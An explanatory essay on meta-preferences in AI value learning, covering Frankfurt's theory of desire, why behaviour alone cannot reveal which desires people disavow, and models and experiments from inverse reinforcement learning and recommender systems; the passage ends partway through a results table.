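# Preferences about preferences in value learning: can an AI system predict which desires people disavow?

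## Desires people have but do not want

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. A smoker who wishes to stop craving cigarettes has one, and so does someone who is glad to love music. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the idea famous in 1971 as part of a theory of free will. It has since entered value learning, a branch of AI research in which a system infers what people want from evidence instead of pursuing a goal its designers fixed in advance. Some researchers in that field propose that a system should record people's meta-preferences and use them to strengthen, weaken or discard their ordinary desires.

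Suppose a woman craves sugar most afternoons, usually gives in, and would take a pill to remove the craving. She also loves jokes, and would refuse a pill that removed that love, even if it were safe and left her not missing them. Both tastes may be accidents of evolution. A liking for sugar plausibly helped ancestors who seldom found much of it, and it persists in people who can buy it at any hour. Scientists still debate what role humour evolved to fill, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they add that it must have been useful or at least a side effect of something useful. If an accidental origin were enough to discredit a taste, she would have reason to give up both.

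Her craving and her love of jokes are object-level preferences, which are about the world or her own experience. Her wish to lose the craving is a meta-preference, a preference about another preference. She endorses a preference if she wants to keep it and have it count, and disavows it if she wants to be rid of it or have it not count. Her verdict on a preference is her considered judgement on whether to keep, weaken or discard it.

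The idea of disavowing a preference requires a fairly broad definition of "preference". Economists often treat choosing one option over another as showing a preference for it, and on that definition a person who eats a biscuit while wishing she didn't crave it simply prefers the biscuit. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking, which covers both the craving and her dislike of it. The paper's own example of disavowal is people with racist or sexist instincts who would rather not have them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems change their users' preferences, applies "meta-preferences" to constraints on which policies a system may follow, such as a limit on how far it may shift someone's beliefs.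 A person could hold firm views about those constraints while having no opinion about her own cravings.

The pills test what she approves of now, not how content she would be afterwards, since she would probably be content after either one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a pill that would leave a person obsessed with making tiny titanium cubes. Anyone who had swallowed it would beg to keep the obsession, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this is obviously no reason to swallow it. They also distinguish a drive from the mental machinery that endorses it. Humans enjoy following their curiosity and tend to approve of that enjoyment, but a mind could have had the enjoyment without the approval. She enjoys jokes and approves of enjoying them, but she has a drive for sugar without approving of it.

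### Conflict, disavowal and the wish to change

A dieter who wants both to eat cake and to be slim has a goal conflict. Both wants are object-level preferences, and the dieter may not object to having either of them. A cake without calories would resolve the conflict. A woman who disavows her craving for sugar may object to the craving itself or only to its effects. Suppose someone gives her a perfect, harmless sweetener. If she still minds spending her afternoons thinking about biscuits, she objects to the craving itself. If nothing about the craving bothers her anymore, she objected only to its effects on her health or weight, and she had a goal conflict too.

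Conflicting desires and meta-preferences often occur together, because people form views about which of their desires should win. Franklin and colleagues describe self-regulation as long-term goals overriding short-term pleasures, and they count a person's view about which should win, and what should be given up for it, as a meta-preference. A dieter who only feels torn between the two does not yet have such a view.

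Wanting a desire to change in future is different from disapproving of it now. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin, both at University College London, call the wish for change a conative preference. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), they report that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them more, because he feels he is missing a whole cuisine. The dislike is hardly shameful, but he would prefer to change or lose it later. Conversely, someone may be embarrassed by their fondness for bad action films and still not want to lose it. Ashton and Franklin concede that the difference seems slight, and the paper by Franklin and colleagues from the same year does not separate the two, defining meta-preferences as covering what one's preferences are or shall be.

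The difference matters for a system that is meant to help. It could help the dieter by finding a better cake. It could help the woman with the craving by no longer treating the craving as a reason to bring her sugar. The mushroom-hater might welcome being gradually introduced to mushroom dishes, even though he dislikes them now, but a system that tries to change people's tastes raises separate concerns about manipulation.

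### Frankfurt's addicts

Most of the vocabulary for describing desires people have but do not want comes from Frankfurt's 1971 paper, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Lecture notes from Pomona College define the terms as follows. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves the person to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will.

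Frankfurt's example of a doctor who treats addicts shows why second-order desires need to be distinguished from second-order volitions. The doctor wants to crave a drug so that he can know what the craving is like, but he has no wish to take it. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Compatibilism* (2019) describes the craving as a desire he wants to have but leave unsatisfied. He therefore has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in its favour. A value-learning system that recorded only "wants to want the drug", and gave the craving more influence as a result, would be badly wrong about what he wants. By contrast, a dieter described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a second-order volition, because she is frustrated by her sugar cravings and wants her desire for health to be more effective in guiding what she eats.

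Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict has a desire to take the drug and a desire not to, and wants the second to win, but it loses. Frankfurt thinks this addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is "a force other than ...". The wanton addict may have the same two desires but has no preference about which wins. Frankfurt calls any creature without second-order volitions a wanton, including animals and small children. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, teaching notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he would try to restore the desire if it began to weaken.

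The woman with two tastes resembles the unwilling addict in her taste for sugar and the willing addict in her taste for jokes, though on a smaller scale. She refuses the second pill, much as the willing addict would restore his desire if it began to fade. The dieter who is merely torn between cake and slimness is like the wanton, at least on that subject.

Frankfurt was explaining what it is to be a person and to have free will, not proposing a rule for what anyone should give the addict. On his account, the willing addict takes the drug freely, but the addict's will is not free, because the desire for the drug would win whatever the addict thought of it. Using his distinction between first-order and second-order desires to decide which desires a machine should serve goes beyond his account. It also faces an objection that Gary Watson raised in 1975, that a person can feel as alienated from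 a second-order desire as from a first-order one. It is less controversial that people have attitudes toward their own desires. Frankfurt (2005) later restated this as a capacity to step back from what is going on in one's own mind, to approve or disapprove of the feelings one finds there, and to want to remain that sort of person or become another.

### Liking what one likes

Ashton and Franklin arrange the possibilities in a two-by-two table, by whether a person likes or dislikes something and whether they like or dislike having that attitude. The film and exercise examples below are theirs.

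| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having this attitude** | Righteous pleasure: loving jokes and being glad of it | Righteous hatred: an ex-smoker who now finds smoke disgusting, and is pleased |
| **Dislikes having this attitude** | Guilty pleasure: enjoying a certain film and wishing one did not | Guilty hatred: disliking exercise and disliking that about oneself |

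The right-hand column shows that people disavow aversions as well as cravings. Someone who feels guilty about hating exercise, for example, would presumably be grateful if a system did not satisfy that object-level preference by sparing them all exertion.

The table has no cell for the wanton, who likes the drug and has no attitude to liking it. Plenty of ordinary tastes must be like that, since few people have an opinion about their preference for window seats. The table also doesn't show how strong these attitudes are. The sugar craving and the regrettable film are both guilty pleasures, but the woman with the craving wants it gone, while the person who likes the film might be happy to keep watching it regularly and feel slightly silly. Knowing that someone dislikes liking something is therefore not enough to tell what they want done about it.

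### What choices reveal

Value learners are commonly built to learn from watching what people do. The system represents what a person wants by a reward function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person wants more. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer that function from observed behaviour. The inference needs some assumption about how wants lead to actions. Franklin and colleagues note that the usual assumption is that the person is rational, or "noisily rational", meaning that they mostly choose what they want but sometimes make mistakes.

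Suppose the woman chooses a biscuit over an apple on nine afternoons out of ten, and a comedy over a documentary on nine evenings out of ten. In a standard version of noisy rationality, the odds of choosing one option over another equal *e* raised to the power of the difference in their rewards. Odds of nine to one therefore give a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, in both cases. A system that acted on this reward function would give equal weight to providing her with biscuits instead of apples and comedies instead of documentaries.

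The function may predict very well what she will do tomorrow, but 2.2 measures only how reliably each taste moves her. In Frankfurt's terms, her choices are evidence about her will, but they do not by themselves show whether it is the will she wants, which is what her disavowal is about. All three of Frankfurt's addicts take the drug, so no one could tell which is which from a record of drug-taking alone.

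A longer record of a person's behaviour would contain some hints that she disavows her desire for biscuits. She might avoid the supermarket aisle that sells them, or ask a colleague to hide the tin. But someone saving money, or a dieter whose goals simply conflict, could do the same. To read these acts as disavowal, a system needs a normative assumption about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed formally in 2018 that, without such assumptions, observing a person is not enough to infer both their preferences and their degree of rationality.

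Learning that she "wants" a biscuit doesn't help much either, because, as Frankfurt noticed, the word implies little. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare lists seven conditions he thought were compatible with wanting to do something, including feeling nothing at the prospect, wanting to refrain from it, and preferring to die rather than do it.

Franklin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommender systems, the software that picks which songs or videos to offer, mostly relied on past behaviour, and that companies had widely dropped designs that used people's own ratings because these were worse at predicting what users did. That is a fair test of prediction, but it is close to useless here for judging whether a system serves people, because a craving that someone hates and cannot resist is one of the easiest things about them to predict.

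### Whose verdict?

A better system would have to predict that she disavows the sugar and endorses the jokes. It could not do this just by learning that humour is good and sugar is bad, since other people judge the same tastes differently. Zürcher, Elger and Trachsel (2019), in *The notion of free will and its ethical relevance for decision-making capacity*, discuss a woman who sees herself as someone who may have one ice cream a week. When the week is up, she fully endorses her desire for a cone. Her liking is much like the other woman's, but she endorses it, even though, as they point out, an observer might trace that endorsement to a bodily urge.

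There is some reason to think an AI system could predict which desires people disavow. Ashton and Franklin, drawing on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, hold that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. They also ask, without offering data, whether people who enjoy something as a guilty pleasure go on to like different things from people who just enjoy it. If so, a system could learn to detect disavowal from ordinary records of people's choices.

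Even if an AI system correctly predicted all her attitudes, they would still conflict, and something would have to resolve the conflict. Armstrong has proposed a synthesis procedure that combines a person's conflicting preferences and meta-preferences into one reward function. In its introduction to *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute explains that the AI would do most of the inferring, while people would have to build in the assumptions, the definitions and the synthesis process. In the preference-change paper, Armstrong and his co-authors caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held ordinary preference, which means someone has to decide how weak is too weak.

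That decision can change the outcome for both of her tastes. Suppose she wishes the craving gone and also has a faint feeling that she ought to be a more serious person. If the designers rule that meta-preferences always prevail, the system discards the craving, as she wants, but also the jokes. If they rule that the stronger attitude prevails, the jokes survive, but so does the craving whenever it is stronger than her wish to be free of it. She would reject part of each result. Designers who already knew her verdicts might be able to adjust a rule between these two until it matched them exactly. Predicting her verdict on a taste she has not yet told anyone about would be a harder test of that rule.

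## Inferring disavowed desires from behaviour

A system that could tell which desires people disavow just by observing them would take up none of their time and wouldn't depend on their being honest or articulate. The main argument that observation is not enough comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

One model describes a person by two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. Together, R and p produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π, so inferring R is a bit like trying to recover two numbers from their sum.

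Any reward function fits a person's behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π, the person's actual policy. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function without an assumption about the planner.

### Three readings of a smoker

Suppose a man lights a cigarette at every break. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three extreme pairs that fit any policy whatsoever, and applied to him they look like this:

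| Reading | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Cigarettes |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Keeping cigarettes away from him |
| Reflex | 0 | 0 | Smokes, whatever the rewards are | Nothing in particular |

All three readings predict that he will smoke at the next break, and watching him at later breaks cannot show which one is correct. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, calls preferences like these "prediction-identical". It notes that when two scientific theories make all the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people use. The choice of reading makes a large difference to the smoker, because an assistant might buy him cigarettes on one reading and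 throw them away on another. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem showing that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) is at least half the worst regret possible. The smoker's behaviour cannot rule out that reward function.

None of these readings describes Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants to quit, manages most of his life competently and fails specifically around the drug. That is a fourth pair. Most people who knew the smoker would probably choose it first, and the problem is to give an AI system some reason to do the same.

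### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so the program for any pair that fits must be roughly as long as the program for the policy, or longer. The rational, perverse and reflex readings come very close to that minimum, because a programmer can build each of them from the policy with a few extra lines, such as "give 1 to whatever he does".

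The unwilling-addict reading must also include which of the addict's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Human error is complicated. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible reading from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, their negatives fit it too, and negating both adds almost nothing to the length of the program. For the unwilling addict, the opposite reading is that he wants to be ill, poor and friendless but usually fails to get what he wants, with smoking as one of the few exceptions.

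These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible reading had the shortest name. Armstrong and Mindermann also give only informal arguments for their conjecture that a sensible reading must be more complex than the extreme ones. But the sign-flipping argument doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity can't identify what the smoker wants. Armstrong and Mindermann try other measures of simplicity, including ones that count a program's running time, and find that similar tricks defeat them.

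### The nicotine patches

Watching the smoker for longer would not resolve the ambiguity. Last month he bought nicotine patches, which suggests that he wants to quit, but every reading can explain the purchase. The rational smoker wanted some patches, perhaps for a long flight. The perverse smoker wanted not to own any, and the reflex smoker bought them as automatically as he reaches for his lighter. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so π already includes the purchase.

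The same problem arises in a more realistic case. Suppose he smokes on Monday, buys patches on Tuesday and smokes again on Wednesday with the patches in a drawer. The lapse may be the smoking, or it may be buying the patches, if he did so out of guilt after his sister's visit and now thinks they were a waste of money. The ambiguity about whether he wants to smoke has become an ambiguity about whether he wants to want to, and as with the hidden biscuit tin, only a normative assumption could settle which act was the lapse.

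Formally, a person's remark that he wishes he could stop doing something is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann further caution against treating people's assessments of themselves as the truth about what they want, because these assessments vary with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

People nevertheless judge smokers all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which did not come from observation alone. They are somewhat optimistic, because a few such assumptions might let a machine learn the rest from data.

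They also consider looking at the processes in a person's brain. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may be trying to win Bob's money and relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens, and be trying to flatter him by losing. The two motives have exactly opposite reward functions but lead to the same act in this hand. An observer who could see that her decision depended on the cards, and not on Bob's manner, would know that she wanted the money. But the observer would first have to know which process in her brain represented the cards. Armstrong's later work approaches this difficulty through people's own mental models.

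### Assuming a shape for the error

Other researchers avoid the ambiguity by assuming that people's errors take a particular form. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) also begins with someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit.

Their model allows for two kinds of systematic error. People may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. They may also discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 today. But if the two payments are 30 and 31 days away, the $100 is worth $3.23 and the $110 is worth $3.44, so the person prefers the larger sum. Thirty days later, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

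Evans and colleagues apply this to a small map with two doughnut shops and a vegetarian café. A "naive" agent, which doesn't foresee its own changes of mind, sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A "sophisticated" agent foresees these changes and takes a longer route that keeps it away from the doughnuts. The learner assigns a probability to each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, sophistication and randomness, according to how well the combination explains the agent's route. Unless the naive agent is behaving very randomly, the learner can infer from its route that the agent values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

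The case most relevant to disavowal has three episodes. The agent eats doughnuts in two of them and takes the long detour to the café in the other. A learner that doesn't account for hyperbolic discounting infers that the agent prefers doughnuts, and has to treat the detour as noise. The model that does account for it gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café. Like the nicotine patches, the detour can be a way of guarding against an error, and the model can use it as evidence because Evans and colleagues have assumed what kind of error that might be.

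They then compared the model with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% (±7 percentage points) thought the agent preferred the café. In a separate experiment, 120 people saw earlier episodes suggesting that the agent liked the café, followed by either the naive or the sophisticated route. They rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation. Without the earlier episodes, both people and the model more often explained the routes by false beliefs or ordinary preferences.

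The agreement is encouraging but rather weak. An even split among the judges would be within the margin of error, and a 59% degree of belief isn't the same kind of quantity as a 54% share of people. More importantly, the judges were explaining a fictional agent's movements, so nobody could ask the agent whether they were right. The experiments support only the claim that the model makes normative assumptions similar to the judges'. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority for later work.

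The model also does not show whether a person disavows a desire. It treats the person's undiscounted preference as the real one and impatience as a bias. But someone might prefer the café from a distance and still be happy to be a person who sometimes gives in to a doughnut. The model cannot represent that attitude because it includes preferences about food but not preferences about those preferences.

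### Doughnuts and kale

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models the conflict within a person more explicitly. It divides the decision-maker into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slower, deliberate System 2, each with its own reward function. In one example, a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. The doughnut is worth 1 and the smoothie 0 under System 1's reward function, while the doughnut is worth −1 and the smoothie 1 under System 2's.

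System 1 proposes the doughnut. Overriding the proposal takes self-control, and its cost is a number ψ (psi) multiplied by the System 1 reward that the person forgoes. The person picks whichever option has the higher System 2 reward after subtracting this cost. For a snack to eat now:

- The doughnut scores −1, with no control cost.
- The kale scores 1 − ψ, because it means forgoing a System 1 reward of 1.

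Kale therefore wins if ψ is at most 2.

Now suppose the person is choosing today what to eat tomorrow. Each system discounts tomorrow's rewards by its own factor, γ₁ for System 1 and γ₂ for System 2, and γ₁ is smaller because System 1 is more impatient. The doughnut scores −γ₂ and the kale scores γ₂ − ψγ₁. Kale wins if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁, which is a higher limit.

If γ₁ = 0.5, γ₂ = 0.9 and ψ = 3, the limit for today is 2, so the person eats the doughnut, which scores −1 compared with −2 for the kale. The limit for tomorrow is 2 × 0.9/0.5 = 3.6, so the person orders kale for tomorrow, which scores −0.6 compared with −0.9 for the doughnut. No one with a single stable reward function and ordinary exponential discounting would make both choices, so the reversal is evidence of inner conflict.

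The reversal appears only when the control cost ψ lies between 2 and 3.6. A person with a control cost of 4 chooses the doughnut both for today and for tomorrow, and on this evidence looks like someone who has no objection to doughnuts, even though System 2 dislikes them as much as before. In the model, choices made further ahead can reveal this dislike. For choices made two days ahead, the upper limit rises to 2 × (0.9/0.5)², or about 6.5, so this person would order kale. Many ordinary records of behaviour don't contain such choices, because although people can book a gym class days ahead, few order cigarettes that way.

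Peysakhovich tested what happens when a learner assumes the wrong structure. He simulated two-system agents moving around a grid with a doughnut and a kale smoothie, then fitted several learners to their movements. Agents that started next to the doughnut ate it, so a learner that assumed rationality inferred that they liked doughnuts. It would have been wrong about whether such an agent would prefer a doughnut or nothing. Learners with the correct two-system structure inferred that only System 1 liked doughnuts. However, a two-system learner that assumed System 1 could not anticipate System 2's later actions drew the wrong conclusion about agents whose System 1 could. The conditions were also favourable, since the agents were simulated and the learners had the agents' true discount factors.

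Peysakhovich argues that the two-system model gives a clear standard for whether an intervention has helped someone, provided that System 2's utility is the person's true utility. This is a normative assumption, and the behaviour supports it no better than the assumption that System 1's utility is the true one. With a control cost of 3, the person's choices maximise System 2's reward plus three times System 1's. They also maximise System 1's reward plus a third of System 2's, because dividing the total by three doesn't change which option scores highest. The second description fits a person who wants doughnuts and puts up with an unwelcome diet. Both descriptions predict a doughnut today and kale tomorrow. For a craving, most people would presumably accept that System 2's utility is the true one, but this is less obvious for laughter and play, which are also fast and automatic.

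### Long sessions and return visits

Online platforms face this problem too. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may want the host to move the bowl. A well-meaning host who judges by how much the guest eats will refill it in either case.

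In their model, a user looks at one item after another. System 2 gets value from each item for as long as its interest lasts, and would then rather leave. But every item also has some probability p of appealing to System 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness". Let q be the probability, after each item, that System 2 is still interested, let v be the average value of an item, and let W be the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Then:

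- The expected session length is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).
- The expected value to the user is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Moreishness adds the same number of items, p/(1 − p), to every session, and each extra item costs the user W. Suppose that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. As the platform makes its content more moreish, the sessions get longer and worse:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
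|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Beyond that point, System 2 expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user stops coming. In the platform's data, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits. In this example, the content that maximises engagement is worth exactly nothing to the user.

The platform could also have reached nine items per session with content that had no moreishness but held System 2's interest for longer. Those sessions would be worth 9 to the user instead of 1. The platform can't tell the two cases apart from session length, even though Kleinberg and colleagues assume it only wants its users to be happy. They don't think moreish content is always bad, since System 2 may enjoy it more too. Like Peysakhovich, they stipulate that System 2's preferences are the person's "actual" ones.

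If time on the platform is a poor signal, another kind of behaviour might be a better one. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose looking at whether people come back. Their idea is that a useful visit makes people more likely to return for a long time afterwards, while a merely moreish one produces a pull that soon fades. They model arrivals with a Hawkes process, a type of random process in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. A visit t days ago adds

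α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

to the current rate of visits. The α terms are the expected numbers of further visits that the visit triggers through System 1 and System 2, and the β terms are the rates at which the two effects fade. The System 1 effect fades faster.

Suppose both α terms are 0.3, and the fading rates are 1 per day for System 1 and 0.1 per day for System 2. Immediately after a visit, System 1 adds 0.3 visits per day and System 2 adds 0.03. A week later, System 1 adds about 0.0003 and System 2 about 0.015, so almost all of the remaining effect comes from System 2. By relating what people saw on each visit to when they came back, a learner can estimate separately what each person finds moreish and what they find useful.

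Agarwal and colleagues, who worked at Meta, prove that the two effects can be told apart under certain conditions. In their simulations, recommendations based on estimated utility served users much better than recommendations based on engagement, but they did not test the method on real users. The proof shows only that the data can separate a fast-fading effect from a slow-fading one. The researchers assume that the slow-fading effect represents what people really want. That assumption is sensible for clickbait but not for cigarettes, which can draw people back after months without smoking. The researchers say that they do not model long-term addiction.

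### Learning the errors from data

All of these models depend on a researcher choosing the right kind of error in advance, and choosing the wrong kind can be worse than choosing none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month before the deadline and still misses it after several late nights. The student has underestimated how long the work would take. A system that modelled only impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

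Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this requires assumptions, so they looked for weak ones. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to rational or that the system already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. When they assumed near-rationality, the network first learned to imitate a perfectly rational agent and then adjusted to fit the person's behaviour.

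The researchers tested this on simulated agents with various biases in small grids, and measured how much of the available reward someone would get by acting on what the system had inferred. On average, the version that assumed near-rationality obtained 86% and the version with some known rewards obtained 90%. The same kind of network obtained 67% when it assumed perfect rationality and 80% when it assumed noisy rationality. Learning the biases helped, but the neural network also introduced error. For a perfectly rational agent, the two learning methods obtained about 86% and 87%, while an exact planner with the correct assumption obtained 98%. The researchers called their findings mixed, and thought that systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

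Removing the assumption of near-rationality, by skipping the initial training on a rational agent, cut the share of reward from 86% to about 3%. Yet this version was better at predicting what the agents would do. For the rational agent, it predicted 72% of moves in new grids correctly, compared with 64% for the version that had the initial training. The exact planner, which recovered the reward almost perfectly, predicted only 26% correctly, partly because several moves were often equally good. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that a perfect prediction of behaviour is compatible with any reward function, and in this experiment a real algorithm got better at predicting behaviour while getting much worse at inferring what the agent wanted.

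Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate a system's assumptions about human error must be for it to infer what a person wants. They proved that an arbitrarily small mistake in the model of a person can lead to a very large mistake about what the person wants, but their example requires the person's biases to fall on exactly the actions that the system happens to observe. Under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition requires that making chocolate more rewarding never leads a chocolate-lover to switch to vanilla. Simulations with several common biases, and data from people playing a simple spaceship-landing game, were consistent with this second, more reassuring result.

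This helps anyone who has a roughly correct model of human error, but it doesn't show how to tell whether a model is roughly correct. That would require comparing the model's predictions with how the person acts given what they truly want, which is unknown. Hong and colleagues deliberately set aside whether behaviour is enough to identify the reward.

### Work from 2026

Researchers have since scaled these methods up a great deal, but the methods still depend on assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the machine-learning methods and their counterparts in economics. It describes the goal of both fields as inferring preferences on the assumption that people are rational, and lists a challenge they still share, which is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The largest published application Rawat and Rust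 know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes people prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. However, people rarely disavow their preferences about routes.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that a person's way of acting is fixed, which earlier work on imperfect decision-makers, including that of Evans and colleagues, had made. It studies how to infer the preferences of people who are new to something and still finding out what they like. This should help with mistakes that experience corrects. It would probably help less with a long-term smoker's desire for cigarettes, since someone who has smoked for thirty years presumably has little left to find out about them.

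The closest successor to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October. It considers a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the outcomes, but misperceives some of them. Suppose that an option is satisfying 40% of the time, and that the user mistakes half of the unsatisfying outcomes for satisfying ones. The option will then seem satisfying 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time, and the user will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the option really were satisfying 70% of the time. Someone who sees only the choices can only guess which user made them, however many choices they see.

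Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere. A user with confirmation bias is more likely to overlook a disappointment the more confidently they expect satisfaction. To test for this bias, the observer makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures distinguishes the two as reliably as the observer likes. The test can fail when the misperception is fixed regardless of what the user expects. Nobody has settled whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias.

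This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows how the person would respond to every intervention and still can't identify the reward. The interventions work because Biechy and colleagues assume that the user is one of two precisely specified types. The interventions also detect a mistaken belief about how good something is, but a person can disavow a craving while knowing exactly how good it feels to satisfy it. If someone secretly gave the smoker nicotine-free cigarettes for a week, he would probably change brands whether or not he wanted to quit.

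## Asking people which desires they endorse

A designer who wants to know whether the smoker would rather not crave cigarettes could ask him. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommender systems, argues that a system that respected its users' meta-preferences could hardly avoid asking them what they want it to recommend.

The direct approach is to ask many people which desires they endorse, train a model to predict their answers, and build a system that acts on the predicted answers instead of on predicted choices. Trusting what a smoker says about his desire to smoke over his cigarette purchases is still a normative assumption. The assumption is easy to accept if he understands the question and has no reason to distort his answer, but people's answers often depend on who is asking, when and how.

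### What people ideally want to read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built two recommenders for news articles, one based on what people actually want to read and the other on what they would ideally want to read. In a training study, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts about articles. For each post they answered "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" on a 100-point scale. They also rated how likely they were to read the article now and to save it for later.

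The researchers define an ideal preference as one that a person wants to have, which makes it a meta-preference, but the question they ask is looser than that. Someone who answers 90 for an article about pensions may wish she found pensions more interesting, or may just mean that she would read the article if she had a free afternoon.

Khambatta and colleagues then picked ten articles for which the two ratings tended to differ. For each article they trained two random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One predicted a person's actual rating and the other their ideal rating, both from the person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42 articles. The system could therefore infer what new users ideally wanted from those 84 ratings without asking them, using patterns among the people who had answered the question. It makes sense that the save-for-later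 ratings carried some information about ideals, since saving an article for later is a bit like ordering tomorrow's kale in Peysakhovich's model.

The predictions were rough, missing by about 25 points on average. But the article with the highest predicted score was among the person's own top three at least 55% of the time, compared with about 30% for a random pick.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 posts and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get the article with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or a random one. Participants could choose whether to read the recommended article, but those who declined still had to read it later, so that the ratings that followed didn't come only from people who had wanted it. Both personalised recommenders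 did better than random recommendations on every measure.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders disagreed. Most answers are on a seven-point scale. The last column is in standard deviations, converted from the published test statistics on the assumption that the two groups were about equal in size.

| Outcome | Actual | Ideal | Effect of targeting ideals |
|---|---|---|---|
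| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% | −12 percentage points |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 SD |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 SD |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 SD |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 SD |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 SD |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 SD |

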